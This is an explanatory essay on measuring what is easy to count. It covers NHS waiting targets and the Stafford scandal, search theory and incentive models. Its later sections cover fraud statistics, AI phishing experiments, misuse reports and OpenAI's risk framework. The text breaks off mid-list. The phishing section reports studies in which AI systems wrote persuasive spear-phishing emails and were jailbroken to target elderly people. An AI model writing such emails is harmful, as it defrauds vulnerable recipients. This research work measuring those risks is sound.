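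Later evidence supports the view that long waits are dangerous. HealthExec's *Patients waiting 5-plus hours in the ED before hospital admission face increased mortality risk* reports on a study of more than five million patients treated in England between 2016 and 2018. The risk of death within 30 days rose for patients who waited more than five hours for admission, with one extra death for every 82 patients delayed by six to eight hours. Black (2022), in an editorial in the British Journal of Hospital Medicine, uses such findings to defend the four-hour target against the charge that it is an arbitrary management rule. The findings cannot show that a target is the best way to shorten waits, but they are evidence against the view that officials chose waiting time only because it was easy to measure.

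### Mid Staffordshire

The strongest case against the targets comes from Stafford Hospital, run by the Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust. In March 2009 the Healthcare Commission, then the regulator, reported failings at virtually every stage of the hospital's emergency care and found that managers had pursued targets to the detriment of patients.

Robert Francis, a barrister, chaired two inquiries into what had happened there between 2005 and 2009. The first, which reported in 2010, heard that staff had left patients in soiled bedclothes, put water out of their reach and failed to help those who could not feed themselves. In A&E, untrained staff had decided which patients were most urgent. Helene Donnelly, a nurse in the department, said senior colleagues had told staff to falsify waiting times to avoid breaching the four-hour limit. The hospital had also opened a clinical decision unit,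 which was supposed to reduce demand for beds but gave managers somewhere to put patients who were about to exceed the limit.

In his second report, in 2013, Francis held the trust's board chiefly responsible for failing to listen to patients and staff and for tolerating poor care. He attributed this partly to the board's preoccupation with meeting national waiting targets, balancing the budget and becoming a foundation trust, a status that brought more independence from the government. To save money, the board had cut staff on wards that were already short of nurses.

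Within days of the regulator's report, Talbot (2009) objected in *Damned Targets?* that the truth was "more complicated" than the story of a target culture gone wrong. The four-hour limit cannot alone explain the neglect at Stafford, because every major A&E department in England worked under it and most did not neglect patients as Stafford did. The limit may still have contributed, because a well-staffed department can meet a deadline by treating people faster, while one without enough nurses has fewer honest ways to meet it.

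Another number, Stafford's high death rate, helped to expose the hospital by prompting the regulator to investigate it, as Lilford (2010) recounts in *Using hospital mortality rates to judge hospital performance*. Lilford nevertheless considers overall death rates a bad way to judge hospitals, even though deaths are easy to count and matter to everyone. A hospital can have a high death rate because its patients are sicker, or because of how it records their illnesses. Newspapers turned Stafford's rate into 400 "excess deaths", although the BBC noted that it was impossible to say whether poor care had caused them all. Bruce Keogh, the medical director of the NHS, later condemned the use of such rates to count avoidable deaths as "clinically meaningless and academically reckless".

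Bevan and Hood borrow the terms "dials" for measures that can be read directly and "tin openers" for measures that can only show an inspector where to start asking questions. Stafford's death rate worked well as a tin opener, but people went wrong when they read it as a dial.

### What the ratings left out

In *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?*, a 2006 article in the British Medical Journal, Bevan and Hood add a third and larger group, the aspects of care for which there are no usable data. Much of clinical quality belongs in this group. A trust could therefore earn three stars while one of its services was scandalously bad. Harold Shipman, a family doctor who murdered at least 215 of his patients, would not have damaged the star rating of the organisation he worked for. A study of adult critical care found no relationship between a hospital's stars and the quality of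 that care.

The gastroenterologist Seamus O'Mahony (2017) gives NHS targets, hospital mortality data and quality assurance as examples of the McNamara fallacy in medicine. He sums up the fallacy as "if it cannot be measured, it is not important", which is roughly the third of Yankelovich's four steps. That fits the pressure on hospital managers, who could lose their jobs over a missed target but were much less likely to lose them over care that nobody measured.

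This criticism is less fair to the government, which did consider clinical quality important. After a scandal over children's deaths following heart surgery in Bristol, ministers promised to publish surgical death rates from 2004, adjusted for how ill the patients were. They missed the date because the detailed data were too hard to collect. Meanwhile, they kept rating trusts without this information, which is closer to Yankelovich's second step, disregarding what is hard to measure.

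Neglecting what a target leaves out can do harm even when the measure itself is accurate and useful. A major hospital met its target for how soon it saw new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. According to a parliamentary committee, 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result, and the true number was probably higher. Unlike the ambulance trusts with a spike at eight minutes, the hospital did not need to falsify anything, because new patients did get appointments sooner.

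The harm came from taking time from follow-up appointments as if delaying them had no consequences. The hospital could have prevented it by also counting overdue follow-ups, or by letting eye doctors refuse to postpone patients whose sight was at risk. The second remedy requires no new measure, only that managers remember the follow-up patients and accept a worse score on the target when a doctor says that meeting it would do too much harm.

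### Repairs to the system

Bevan and Hood proposed making cheating harder rather than abolishing targets, because they thought the known alternatives had serious problems too. Officials could publish the general rules but keep some details of the monitoring unpredictable, much as drivers may know where a speed camera is without knowing whether it is switched on. Independent auditors could check the data, and inspectors could visit hospitals and talk to staff. In Bristol, staff had been distressed by what was happening and might have told inspectors about it.

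The government scrapped star ratings in the mid-2000s, but at first the new system relied heavily on trusts' self-assessments and existing data, with fewer visits. The Stafford scandal forced the government to change this approach. Francis made 290 recommendations, covering standards of care, openness, accurate public information and patient involvement, according to *'The Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust Public Inquiry' final report*, a summary by the Health Foundation, a health charity. From 2013 the new regulator, the Care Quality Commission, inspected hospitals with larger teams that included doctors, nurses and members of the public.

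In 2017 NHS England replaced the eight-minute ambulance target. Crews must now reach the most urgent calls in seven minutes on average, and nine out of ten within 15 minutes. This removes most of the reward for shaving a few seconds off a recorded time, because responses of 7 minutes 59 seconds and 8 minutes 1 second have almost the same effect on an average. The 15-minute limit also makes it harder to neglect the calls that take longest to reach, such as those from remote villages.

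The four-hour standard has survived, but in a weaker form. The government lowered the required share of patients from 98 to 95 per cent in 2010, and England as a whole last met it in 2015. From 2019 NHS England tested alternatives, including average waiting times, at 14 trusts, but did not replace the standard with them nationally. The 95 per cent standard formally remained, but the goal for March 2026 was only 78 per cent, which allowed more than one patient in five to wait longer than four hours.

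## When is it a mistake to look where the data are?

Waiting times in English hospitals were both easy to count and worth counting, so using the data that happen to exist is not in itself a mistake. Chomsky overstates a good point when he defends science by saying it has no choice but to look where the light is. Searching in the light takes less effort than searching in the dark and is more likely to turn up whatever is there. Both are reasons to start under the lamp, sometimes even when the keys are probably somewhere else. The strength of those reasons depends on how likely the keys are to be elsewhere and on whether the searcher has already looked under the lamp and found nothing.

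### A rule for where to look

*The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability* (Hong, 2026) traces the mathematics of searching to a US Navy research group that wanted efficient ways to find enemy submarines in the Second World War. The US Coast Guard still plans rescues with software based on this theory.

In one of the theory's simplest problems, someone has hidden an object in one of several boxes, and a searcher wants to find it in the shortest time on average. Lidbetter (2025), in *A Review of Minimum Cost Box Searching Games*, credits the solution to the American statistician David Blackwell and, independently, to a 1965 paper by Black. The searcher should always look next in the place with the highest score:

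score = p × q / c

Here p is the chance that the object is in a given place, q is the chance that one search there would find it if it is there, and c is the time or money a search takes. After each failed search, the searcher updates p for every place and recalculates the scores.

Comparing the two ways to order the next two searches, A and B, shows why the rule works. Searching A first saves the cost of B whenever A succeeds, and searching B first saves the cost of A whenever B succeeds. A should therefore go first if its chance of success times B's cost is greater than B's chance of success times A's cost, which is true exactly when A has the higher score.

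Suppose the drunk thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that his keys are under the lamp and a 90 per cent chance that they are in the park. If they are under the lamp, a one-minute search there has a 90 per cent chance of finding them. If they are in the park, a two-minute search there has a 20 per cent chance.

| Place | p | q | c | Score at the start | p after one failed search under the lamp | New score |
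|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.011 | 0.01 |
| Park | 0.9 | 0.2 | 2 | 0.09 | 0.989 | 0.099 |

The scores are equal at first, so he loses nothing on average by starting under the lamp, even though the keys are nine times as likely to be in the park. If that search fails, either the keys are in the park, which had a probability of 0.9, or they are under the lamp and he missed them, which had a probability of 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.01. The chance that they are under the lamp therefore falls from 0.1 to 0.01 / 0.91, or about 0.011.

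He would be wrong to search under the lamp again when the park's score is ten times as high. On these numbers, he should search the park eleven times before returning to the lamp. By then he would have spent 23 minutes searching and had a 91 per cent chance of finding his keys. Spending all 23 minutes under the lamp would have given him a 10 per cent chance, and staying longer would hardly improve it. In the joke, the policeman asks his question after a few minutes of searching, by which time both men should have moved to the park.

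The drunk in the joke ranks places by how easy they are to search, q / c, and ignores p. The lamp scores 0.9 on that measure and the park scores 0.1. Failing to find the keys changes neither q nor c, so he will keep searching under the lamp no matter how many times he fails.

### Wrong odds and odds of zero

The values of p are only the searcher's beliefs. Hong's examples show that the best plan according to those beliefs can have a lower true chance of success than another plan at every moment of the search. A searcher with badly mistaken beliefs may follow the rule perfectly and do worse than someone who ignores it.

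If a searcher learns from her failures, though, such mistakes usually delay her but don't stop her finding the object. If the drunk had wrongly put the chance that the object was under the lamp at 90 per cent, the rule would have had him search there twice and then try the park, because two failed searches in good light are strong evidence that it is elsewhere. Hong also proves that the true chance of success approaches certainty as a search planned this way goes on.

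This reassurance does not apply to a place the searcher has ruled out completely. If p is zero, the score is zero too, and no number of failures elsewhere will raise it. A man who is certain that his keys are not in the park will therefore never look there, though he would eventually do so if he thought there was a 1 per cent chance of finding them.

### What a find is worth

The rule assumes that there is only one thing to find, so it doesn't need to consider how much a find is worth. When different places may hold different things, the searcher can add a weight, v, for the value of what she might find:

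score = p × q × v / c

This is the value a searcher can expect to find per minute. Suppose a man has dropped a £10 note and a ring worth £500. The note has an even chance of being under the lamp, and the ring has a one in ten chance of being in the park. With the same q and c as before, searching under the lamp yields an expected 0.5 × 0.9 × 10 / 1, or £4.50 a minute. Searching the park yields 0.1 × 0.2 × 500 / 2, or £5 a minute. He should start in the park, although it is darker, slower to search and less likely to contain anything.

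Now suppose the ring was his grandmother's and he has no idea what it is worth. If he leaves v blank, the park drops out of the calculation and he searches under the lamp. In terms of the search rule, this is the McNamara fallacy. Yankelovich's third step, presuming that what isn't measured is unimportant, sets v close to zero. His fourth, denying that it exists, sets p to zero. Either way, the park scores about zero, no matter how poor the prospects are under the lamp.

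People can use v to justify searching anywhere. A man who calls the ring priceless would spend all night in the park, and his number would be as arbitrary as the zero. But he often needs only a rough value to decide. With these odds, searching the park is better if the ring is worth more than £450, and he may be able to judge that without a jeweller. The method helps much less when p is also a guess. If the chance that the ring is in the park is one in a thousand, the ring would have to be worth more than £45,000. Two people who disagree about both numbers can reach opposite conclusions even if neither ignores anything.

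### When the light shows something fairly good

In the streetlight joke, there is nothing to find under the lamp. *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration*, a working paper by Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues (2024, revised June 2025), examines what happens when data reveal an option that is worth having but is not the best one available.

In one of their numerical examples, five people each choose among five projects, twice. Each project has a 70 per cent chance of paying 0, a 10 per cent chance of paying 6 and a 20 per cent chance of paying 15. After the first round everyone learns what the chosen projects pay, and several people can choose the same project without reducing each other's payoff. If they start with no data, each person tries a different project in the first round, and everyone chooses the best one in the second. Each person earns an average of 14.6 over the two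 rounds, and there is a 67 per cent chance that somebody finds a project that pays 15.

Suppose everyone knows from the start that one particular project pays 6. Choosing it twice guarantees 12. Someone who tries an unknown project on her own, and falls back on the 6 if it disappoints, earns 11.4 on average. All five therefore take the 6, each earns 12 instead of 14.6, and nobody finds a 15. Each choice is sensible for the person making it, but the group loses the information that separate attempts would have produced. If they had cooperated, knowing about the 6 would have helped them, because one person could have taken it while the other four explored, and the five would have averaged 15.4.

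The economists tested the idea online in December 2024 with 180 people, mostly students, recruited in Vienna. Players in groups of five looked for gems hidden in five mountains. Each mountain had a 60 per cent chance of holding a topaz, the least valuable gem, a 20 per cent chance of a ruby and a 20 per cent chance of a diamond, the most valuable. As in the model, everyone chose a mountain, saw what the group had found and chose again. In some rounds the experimenters revealed one mountain's gem at the start. In 480 of the 720 rounds, any number of players could collect the full value of the same gem. The table compares, in percentage points, those rounds with ones in which players started with no data.

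| Gem revealed at the start | Earnings, as a share of the maximum | Share of unknown mountains explored | Chance of finding a diamond, if there was one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topaz | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |
| Ruby | −3 | −39 | −56 |
| Diamond | +45 | −81 | No clear change |

The data helped players greatly when they showed the best option, a diamond, and made little difference when they showed a poor one. They did harm when they showed a ruby, the second-best option, because players settled for it. Earnings fell by only about 5 per cent, since a ruby was worth more than half as much as a diamond. The number of diamonds found fell much more, and that would matter more wherever the best find is worth many times the second best.

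Competition weakened the effect. When only the first three players to choose a mountain could collect its gem, seeing a ruby cut the chance of finding a diamond by about 24 percentage points, though that estimate is only weakly significant. When only the first player could collect, seeing a ruby did not change that chance, because everyone else had to look elsewhere.

### Evidence from genetics

The economists then looked for the same pattern in research on the genetic causes of disease, where scientists can choose among more than 19,000 genes. They give the example of Tangier disease, which leaves people with very little HDL cholesterol. In 1982 a study found a moderate link to the gene APOA1, and researchers concentrated on it. They did not identify the real cause, mutations in the gene ABCA1, until 1999. For Gardner syndrome, an inherited disease of the colon, the early leads were all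 weak. Researchers searched more widely and found the cause in 1991, although there had been a similar number of publications on each disease.

Two cases are weak evidence, so the economists examined thousands of diseases in DisGeNET, a database that scores the evidence linking each gene to each disease. They compared diseases whose best lead by 2000 was of medium value with diseases whose leads were all weak. Those with a medium lead were 10.5 percentage points less likely to have a breakthrough, defined as a gene with a score in the top tenth, and a breakthrough took 1.7 years longer on average. These are the full-sample results; the economists give larger figures, 16 points and 2.8 years, in their abstract and introduction.

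A medium lead might also be associated with slow progress because some diseases have no better gene to find. The economists therefore looked only at diseases for which somebody had found a high-value gene by 2019, and a medium lead was still associated with a longer delay. Scientists also tend to study a human gene earlier if mice have a version of it, because experiments on mice are cheaper, and for some diseases more of these convenient genes happen to be of medium value. The economists used this variation in a second test, which gives a drop of 60 points. However, the comparison group in that test includes diseases for which researchers already knew a high-value gene by 2000, so part of the gap comes from how the comparison was set up.

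The DisGeNET score depends partly on how many sources support a link, so a gene that nobody studies can't score highly even if it causes the disease. The laboratory results therefore support the claim that a decent option can discourage exploration better than the genetic results support any estimate of how much this has set back medicine.

### Moving the lamp

Chomsky claims that science has no choice but to look where the light is, but this leaves out the possibility of lighting the park. Once the drunk is almost sure that his keys are in the park, he can expect to need five searches, which would take ten minutes. A torch that made the park as easy to search as the pavement under the lamp would cut this to just over a minute, so fetching it would be worthwhile if that took less than about nine minutes.

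Better research tools seem to change where scientists look. *The human genome and drug discovery after a decade* (2011), an analysis of publications on human proteins, reports that a genetic link to disease strongly influenced what scientists studied, but the availability of research tools mattered more. Scientists became much less reluctant to study neglected parts of the genome once they had the tools. Hoelzemann and colleagues draw a similar lesson and recommend public "floodlights", such as the Human Genome Project, that cover a whole field instead of adding detail where there is already plenty.

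### Paying people to stay in the light

Even someone who knows that unmeasured things matter may keep looking where the data are if her employer rewards that. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modelled a worker who has several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. One of their examples is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores, which can measure basic skills but capture much less of pupils' curiosity or creative thinking.

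In the model, spending more effort on one task makes effort on the others more burdensome for the worker. A bonus for test scores raises the reward for teaching basic skills but not for encouraging curiosity, so the teacher moves effort from curiosity to basic skills. This can happen even if nobody cheats and the test measures basic skills perfectly. An English hospital shifted its effort in a similar way when it postponed follow-up eye appointments to see new patients sooner.

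The employer should therefore set the bonus below the value of the measured work. If the test is perfectly accurate, the best bonus for a little more effort is:

bonus = value of the measured work − (value of the unmeasured work × amount of it displaced)

Suppose an extra hour on basic skills is worth 10 to the pupils and an hour of discussion is worth 15. If each extra hour on basic skills displaces half an hour of discussion, the best bonus is 10 − 7.5, or 2.5. If it displaces 40 minutes, the best bonus is zero, even though basic skills are valuable and the employer can measure them exactly.

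Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a stronger result for a homeowner who hires a builder. She can measure whether he finishes on time but not his attention to detail, without which the job is worthless to her. Any bonus for finishing on time would lead him to put all his effort into speed. She does best to pay a fixed wage, because he then has no reason to favour either task and is willing to divide his time as she asks.

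The result assumes that workers will do some work without a bonus because they don't mind it up to a point. A builder who worked only when paid for each result would do nothing for a fixed wage. Where this is a worry, a remedy in the model is to split the work. One person does the easily measured tasks with strong incentives, and another does the rest with weaker incentives or none. A bonus for the first person then can't draw effort away from the second person's work.

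### When following the data fails

Under the search rule, looking where the data are is a mistake in two situations. The first is when good searches there have failed and the searcher keeps looking there anyway. The second is when something that might be found where data are scarce is valuable enough to justify the lower odds and greater effort of looking for it.

Data also mislead people when the records would probably look the same whether or not the problem existed. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a dam has a flaw that would make it collapse about once a century. Even a flawed dam would have about a 90 per cent chance of surviving ten years, so ten years without a collapse should lower her estimate only to about 47 per cent. Searching the records has a very low q here, though it is worth doing once because it takes almost no effort.

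Following the data is riskier still when an opponent can see where the searcher looks. Lidbetter considers a hider who wants to delay being found. One natural strategy is to favour places that are slow to search and where searches often fail, in proportions that make every place equally promising to the searcher. With the lamp and the park, the hider would choose the park 90 per cent of the time, the same odds as in the worked example. This strategy is the hider's best only in special cases. But if the searcher never looks in a certain place, the hider can stay there forever. The Vietnamese coastal patrols that concentrated on crowded waters gave smugglers a reason to use empty ones.

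People also have less reason to search where data are lacking when they would pay for the search but receive little of its benefit. Players in the gem experiment collected the full value of any diamond they found, and many still settled for a ruby. Someone who discovers a danger before it harms anyone may get much less, because most of the benefit goes to people who will never know they were at risk. Competition may not solve this problem as it did in the experiment, because rivals would also have to pay for the search and would gain just as little.

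## Which AI harms can be counted, and what do the counts leave out?

Fraud is among the best recorded of the harms that AI might make worse. Police and banks count millions of cases a year and record the amount of money involved in most of them. Nobody has publicly documented a biological attack planned with an AI system's help, so no comparable record exists for those attacks. But the fraud figures leave out much of what an evaluator would want to know about AI, and a few years without an attack are weaker evidence of safety than they seem.

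### Fraud figures from the FBI

The Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) is the FBI's website for reporting online crime. It received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, according to the *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). Reported losses were $20.9 billion, 26 per cent more than in 2024, and fraud accounted for about 85 per cent of those losses.

The FBI also published a figure for AI for the first time, as KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) reported. The FBI counted 22,364 AI-related complaints (about 2 per cent of all complaints), with losses of $893 million (about 4 per cent of all losses). The table compares these figures with the totals for some of the main types of crime.

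| Type of crime | All complaints | AI-related complaints | All losses | AI-related losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 72,984 | 4,356 | $8,649m | $632m |
| Business email compromise | 24,768 | 135 | $3,047m | $30m |
| Fake technical support | 47,794 | 574 | $2,135m | $19m |
| Romance and confidence scams | 23,159 | 626 | $929m | $19m |
| Phishing and spoofing | 191,561 | 803 | $216m | $10m |
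| All complaints to IC3 | 1,008,597 | 22,364 | $20,877m | $893m |

Only 0.4 per cent of phishing complaints carry the AI label, but the share that involved AI could be far higher. The label means only that the complaint mentions AI, and someone who never suspects that a language model wrote an email won't mention one. The label can also be applied to fraud committed without AI, since someone who lost money on shares in a sham AI company would presumably mention AI. The FBI's breakdown by type of crime covers only about 60 per cent of the AI-related complaints.

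AI-related investment losses were $632 million, out of more than $8 billion in all investment losses. The FBI argues that this gap demonstrates that many victims don't realise AI was involved. That may be true, but the figures would look the same if most investment fraudsters still worked without AI.

Another reason the phishing losses are probably too low is that the FBI assigns each complaint only one type of crime. If a phishing email leads an accountant to pay a false invoice, the loss may be counted under business email compromise instead. Changes over time are also hard to interpret. Phishing complaints from people aged 60 and over rose about seventeenfold, from 2,856 in 2023 to 48,064 in 2025. AI may have contributed, but so large a rise probably also reflects a change in how people reported phishing or how the FBI classified the complaints.

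Many victims never complain to the FBI. The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, estimates that Americans lost $148.2 billion to online crime in 2025, including $6.3 billion to AI-enabled fraud, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). Both estimates are about 7.1 times the FBI's figures, as is the group's estimate for cryptocurrency losses. The group therefore seems to have applied the same multiplier to every category. If so, its AI figure adds no information about how often fraudsters use AI.

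### Fraud figures from British banks

Britain's closest equivalent is the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the banks' trade body. It puts losses from payment fraud in 2025 at £1.28 billion, across a record 4.06 million cases. In most of these cases, a criminal used someone's card details without permission. Another 248,070 were authorised push payment (APP) frauds, in which the fraudster tricks the victim into sending the money. APP frauds made up 6 per cent of cases but 45 per cent of losses.

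Losses from authorised push payment (APP) fraud reached £316 million in the first half of 2026, 22 per cent more than a year earlier, according to LBC's *Jump in APP scam losses* (2026). Over the same period, the number of unauthorised fraud cases fell by 17 per cent.

AI could explain the rise in APP fraud, which depends on persuading people. Ruth Ray, who leads UK Finance's work on economic crime, told FStech, in *UK fraud losses rise to £1.28bn despite reforms*, that AI lets criminals write more sophisticated messages and quickly build websites that make a business look legitimate. But UK Finance also believes, according to The Paypers' *UK Finance*, that better security has made older kinds of fraud harder, which pushes criminals towards scams where victims make the payment themselves. Like most fraud figures, UK Finance's published totals don't isolate AI's share. They group APP fraud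 by type of scam and by where it began, such as online or by phone, so they can't separate the two explanations.

Surveys don't supply what the counts leave out. Barclays found that 78 per cent of British adults believe AI has made scams more convincing, but this figure measures opinion, and most respondents cannot check whether a person or an AI wrote the messages they receive.

The counting rules also affect what the British figures can show. UK Finance counts each defrauded card or account as a case, so a person who loses money on two cards counts twice. It counts only successful frauds, so the number of cases would not change if AI doubled the number of attempts and banks blocked all the extra ones. UK Finance does separately estimate the value of the unauthorised fraud that banks prevent. It records a loss only once someone confirms the fraud, which can take years with investment and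 romance scams. A romance scam that began with an AI-written message in 2025 might not enter the figures until 2027.

Different rules can produce very different totals. *UK Fraud Cases Hit Record High* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the National Fraud Database, another British register, received over 220,000 cases in the first half of 2026, a record for the first half of a year. UK Finance counted nearly 1.8 million cases over the same six months.

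### Why fraud produces so much data

Fraud has so many victims that even if most of them stay silent, enough report it to show trends. Victims usually lose money, which gives analysts a common unit for adding up very different crimes. They also have somewhere to report the loss and often a good reason to. British banks have had to reimburse most victims of APP fraud since October 2024, within limits, and victims recovered 65 per cent of the money lost in the first half of 2026. To get a refund, victims have to tell the bank, and the bank's records feed into the national figures.

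Crimes that lack these features are harder to count, even when they are common. The FBI received more than 75,000 submissions in 2025 about sextortion, in which criminals threaten to publish sexual images of their victims. It warns that shame and fear often keep victims from reporting it. Victims under 20 filed 11,316 of the complaints and reported losing $1.3 million, or about $115 each. Ranking crimes by money lost would put this crime near the bottom, even though its worst harm is plainly not financial.

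The dollar figures for attacks on organisations are also incomplete. Ransomware, software that locks a victim's computers until someone pays, accounted for only $32 million of the losses reported to the FBI in 2025. The FBI calls this figure artificially low because it generally excludes lost business, staff time and repairs, and some victims report no loss at all. If a hospital cancelled operations for a week but paid no ransom, its loss could be recorded as zero.

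### Phishing experiments

Experiments can isolate AI's contribution better than complaints can, because the researchers know who or what wrote each phishing email. In *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2024), Fredrik Heiding and colleagues sent phishing emails to 112 people. In the control group, which received generic phishing emails, 19 to 28 per cent clicked on the links. The rate was 30 to 44 per cent for emails written by GPT-4 and 69 to 79 per cent for emails that people wrote using a set of rules about persuasion.

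Later in 2024, Heiding and colleagues ran a second experiment with 101 people, described in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*. It tested spear phishing, which uses personal details to make an email more convincing. Their AI tool searched the web for information about each person and then wrote a personalised email. Of the people who received these emails, 54 per cent clicked the link, the same share as for emails written by human experts. The share was 56 per cent when a person helped the AI and 12 per cent for generic emails.

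Much of the difference between the click rates of 54 and 12 per cent, which people often quote as the effect of AI, could come from personalisation, because the AI's emails were personalised and the generic ones were not. The comparison with human experts is a better test of what AI adds. The AI was no more persuasive than the experts, but it could do their work at a much lower cost. A criminal who could afford to research 100 targets by hand might now research 100,000. The click rate doesn't measure how many criminals do this, or how many clicks end in a loss.

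The sample was also small, with about 25 people in each of the four groups, so a result of 54 per cent is compatible with a true rate anywhere from roughly 35 to 73 per cent. The AI may therefore have been noticeably better or worse than the experts.

Heiding and Simon Lermen followed this with *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (2025), in which they sent AI-written phishing emails to 108 older volunteers, and about 11 per cent fell for them. Both the emails and the recipients differed from those in the earlier experiments, so the result doesn't show that AI had become less persuasive or that older people are harder to fool. The study also had no comparison group that received human-written emails, so it shows that AI-written emails can deceive older people but not how much the AI added.

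### Misuse reports and incident databases

AI developers can see what people ask their systems to do, which gives them evidence that police and banks lack. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* of August 2025 described a criminal who had used the company's Claude models to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, said in October 2025 that it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024 for breaking its rules.

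Cases like these are direct evidence that criminals use AI, but they are a poor basis for estimating how often. Each developer can report only the misuse that its own monitoring catches. A criminal who downloads an openly available model and runs it on his own computer won't appear in anyone's report. If OpenAI reported 80 networks next time, criminals might have become more active, or OpenAI might have hired more investigators.

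Incident databases try to cover all types of AI harm by collecting cases in which a system caused harm or nearly did. The best known is the AI Incident Database, which relies heavily on news coverage. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) points out that such databases favour highly visible events. A fake video of a celebrity will probably make the news, while a faulty model that turns down loan applicants may not, because each applicant sees only one refusal.

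The databases also don't record how many systems are in use or how often people use them, so their counts alone can't give incident rates. Ten incidents involving medical AI and five involving self-driving cars would not show that medical AI is more dangerous, because there may be far more medical AI systems in use.

Most of the failures that someone catches in time never enter the record. Srivastava and Sah express the expected loss from an automated decision as:

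expected loss = chance of a failure × chance that the failure causes harm × average cost of the harm

In their invented example, a bank uses AI to assess 1,000 loan applications a month, and the system fails on 3 per cent of them, or 30. With almost no human oversight, 85 per cent of the failures cause harm, or about 25 incidents a month. If people review the larger loans, only 15 per cent of the failures cause harm, or four or five incidents a month. An incident database could record five times as many cases from the first arrangement, although the AI fails equally often in both. Someone who judged the AI's reliability by the number of incidents would wrongly conclude that it was more reliable in the second.

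To allow for unreported incidents, Srivastava and Sah recommend a method from the economist Charles Manski. The researcher calculates the answer twice, assuming first that none of the missing cases fit the pattern and then that all of them do. The same method shows how little we can learn from the FBI's figures about AI's share of fraud. Suppose the Consumer Federation of America is right that Americans lost $148.2 billion and the FBI's AI label is accurate for the reported losses. AI's share of the total would be less than 1 per cent if it played no part in the unreported losses, and over 86 per cent if it played a part in all of them. Neither extreme is plausible, but narrowing the range requires evidence about the people who did not report.

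### What a record of zero shows

Developers and governments test whether AI systems could help someone build a mass-casualty weapon, partly through uplift studies, but these tests measure ability rather than count attacks. As of early October 2026, no one had publicly documented a biological, chemical or nuclear attack that AI had made possible. The closest cases involve conventional explosives. In January 2025, for example, police in Las Vegas said that a soldier who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a hotel had used ChatGPT to look up information about explosives.

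ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so the record covers about four years. How much reassurance does it offer? Suppose that attacks happen independently of one another at a constant average rate of r a year. The chance of seeing none in four years is then:

chance of no attacks = e^(−4r)

At a rate of one attack every two years, r is 0.5 and this chance is about 14 per cent. Four quiet years would be somewhat lucky but not very surprising. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the record, statisticians usually look for the rate at which a run of zeros would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

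e^(−4r) = 0.05, so r = ln(20) / 4 ≈ 3 / 4 = 0.75

The 95 per cent upper bound is therefore about 0.75 attacks a year, or one every 16 months. The true rate may be far lower, but the record alone is not enough to establish this. The bound would fall to one attack in 200 years only after 600 years without an attack.

Even the bound of 0.75 assumes a constant rate, which is hard to defend when AI systems are becoming more capable. If the rate instead doubled every year, it would be r, 2r, 4r and 8r over the four years, for a total of 15r. The same calculation gives 15r ≈ 3, so r could be as high as 0.2. The rate would then be 1.6 attacks in the fourth year and 3.2 in the fifth. Nobody has shown that the rate doubles, but four years of zeros can't rule it out.

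The record from before ChatGPT is more reassuring. Terrorists had access to biology textbooks for decades, yet successful biological attacks were very rare. This suggests that few people want to carry out such an attack, few are able to, or both. AI may change little if the main obstacle is that few people want to. But if the main obstacle is a lack of expertise, the older record is a poor guide, because a capable AI system might supply that expertise.

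### Two harms with invented numbers

A rare harm can cost more on average than a common one and still not appear in the record. In an invented example, harm A costs $10 billion every year, while harm B has a 1-in-200 chance each year of costing $4 trillion. B's average cost is $4 trillion / 200, or $20 billion a year, which is twice A's.

After four years, harm A has cost $40 billion. Harm B has probably cost nothing, because it has a 0.5 per cent chance of occurring each year and so a 98 per cent chance of not occurring in four years. An analyst who ranked the two by recorded losses would almost always put A first. Waiting for more data would not help much, because there is about a 61 per cent chance that B would not occur even in a century.

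However, B comes out ahead only because the example assumes a chance of 1 in 200. The table shows what happens with other assumptions.

| Assumed yearly chance of B | Average yearly cost of B | Compared with A | Chance of four years without B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | $200 billion | 20 times as costly | 81% |
| 1 in 200 | $20 billion | Twice as costly | 98% |
| 1 in 400 | $10 billion | Equally costly | 99% |
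| 1 in 4,000 | $1 billion | A tenth as costly | 99.9% |

Four years without B are very likely under each of the last three assumptions, so the record barely helps to choose between them. An analyst who favoured 1 in 4,000 from the start could reasonably keep ranking A first.

Researchers have to estimate the probability from something other than a count of past events. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a research agenda based on a meeting of more than 100 AI specialists, describes the goal of risk assessment as understanding both the severity and the likelihood of a harm. For future harms, it recommends studying how people use AI, forecasting what AI will be able to do, and building models of how it could lead to harm. For a biological attack, such a model might multiply the number of people who would try by the chance that each would succeed with AI's help. Capability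 tests can help estimate that chance, but they can't show how many people would try.

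## How do AI developers choose which dangers to test for?

Some AI developers publish the rules they use to decide which dangers to test for. These rules are good evidence about the streetlight effect because they can show why a developer left a danger out. OpenAI's rules are among the most explicit, and they only partly support the claim that evaluators follow the available data. They prioritize biological weapons, although nobody has documented an AI-enabled biological attack, and would probably exclude ordinary phishing. But they also require that OpenAI be able to measure a danger before making its firmest commitments about it.

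### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out how the company prepares for AI capabilities that could cause severe harm. Version 2, published in April 2025, places the capabilities that OpenAI watches most closely in Tracked Categories. OpenAI promises to measure these for every major release and to have safeguards ready when a model crosses a set threshold. A capability qualifies only if the risk it creates meets all five criteria:

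1. **Plausible.** OpenAI can identify a causal path from the capability to a severe harm.
2. **Measurable.** OpenAI can "construct or adopt capability evaluations" for abilities that "closely track the potential for the severe harm".
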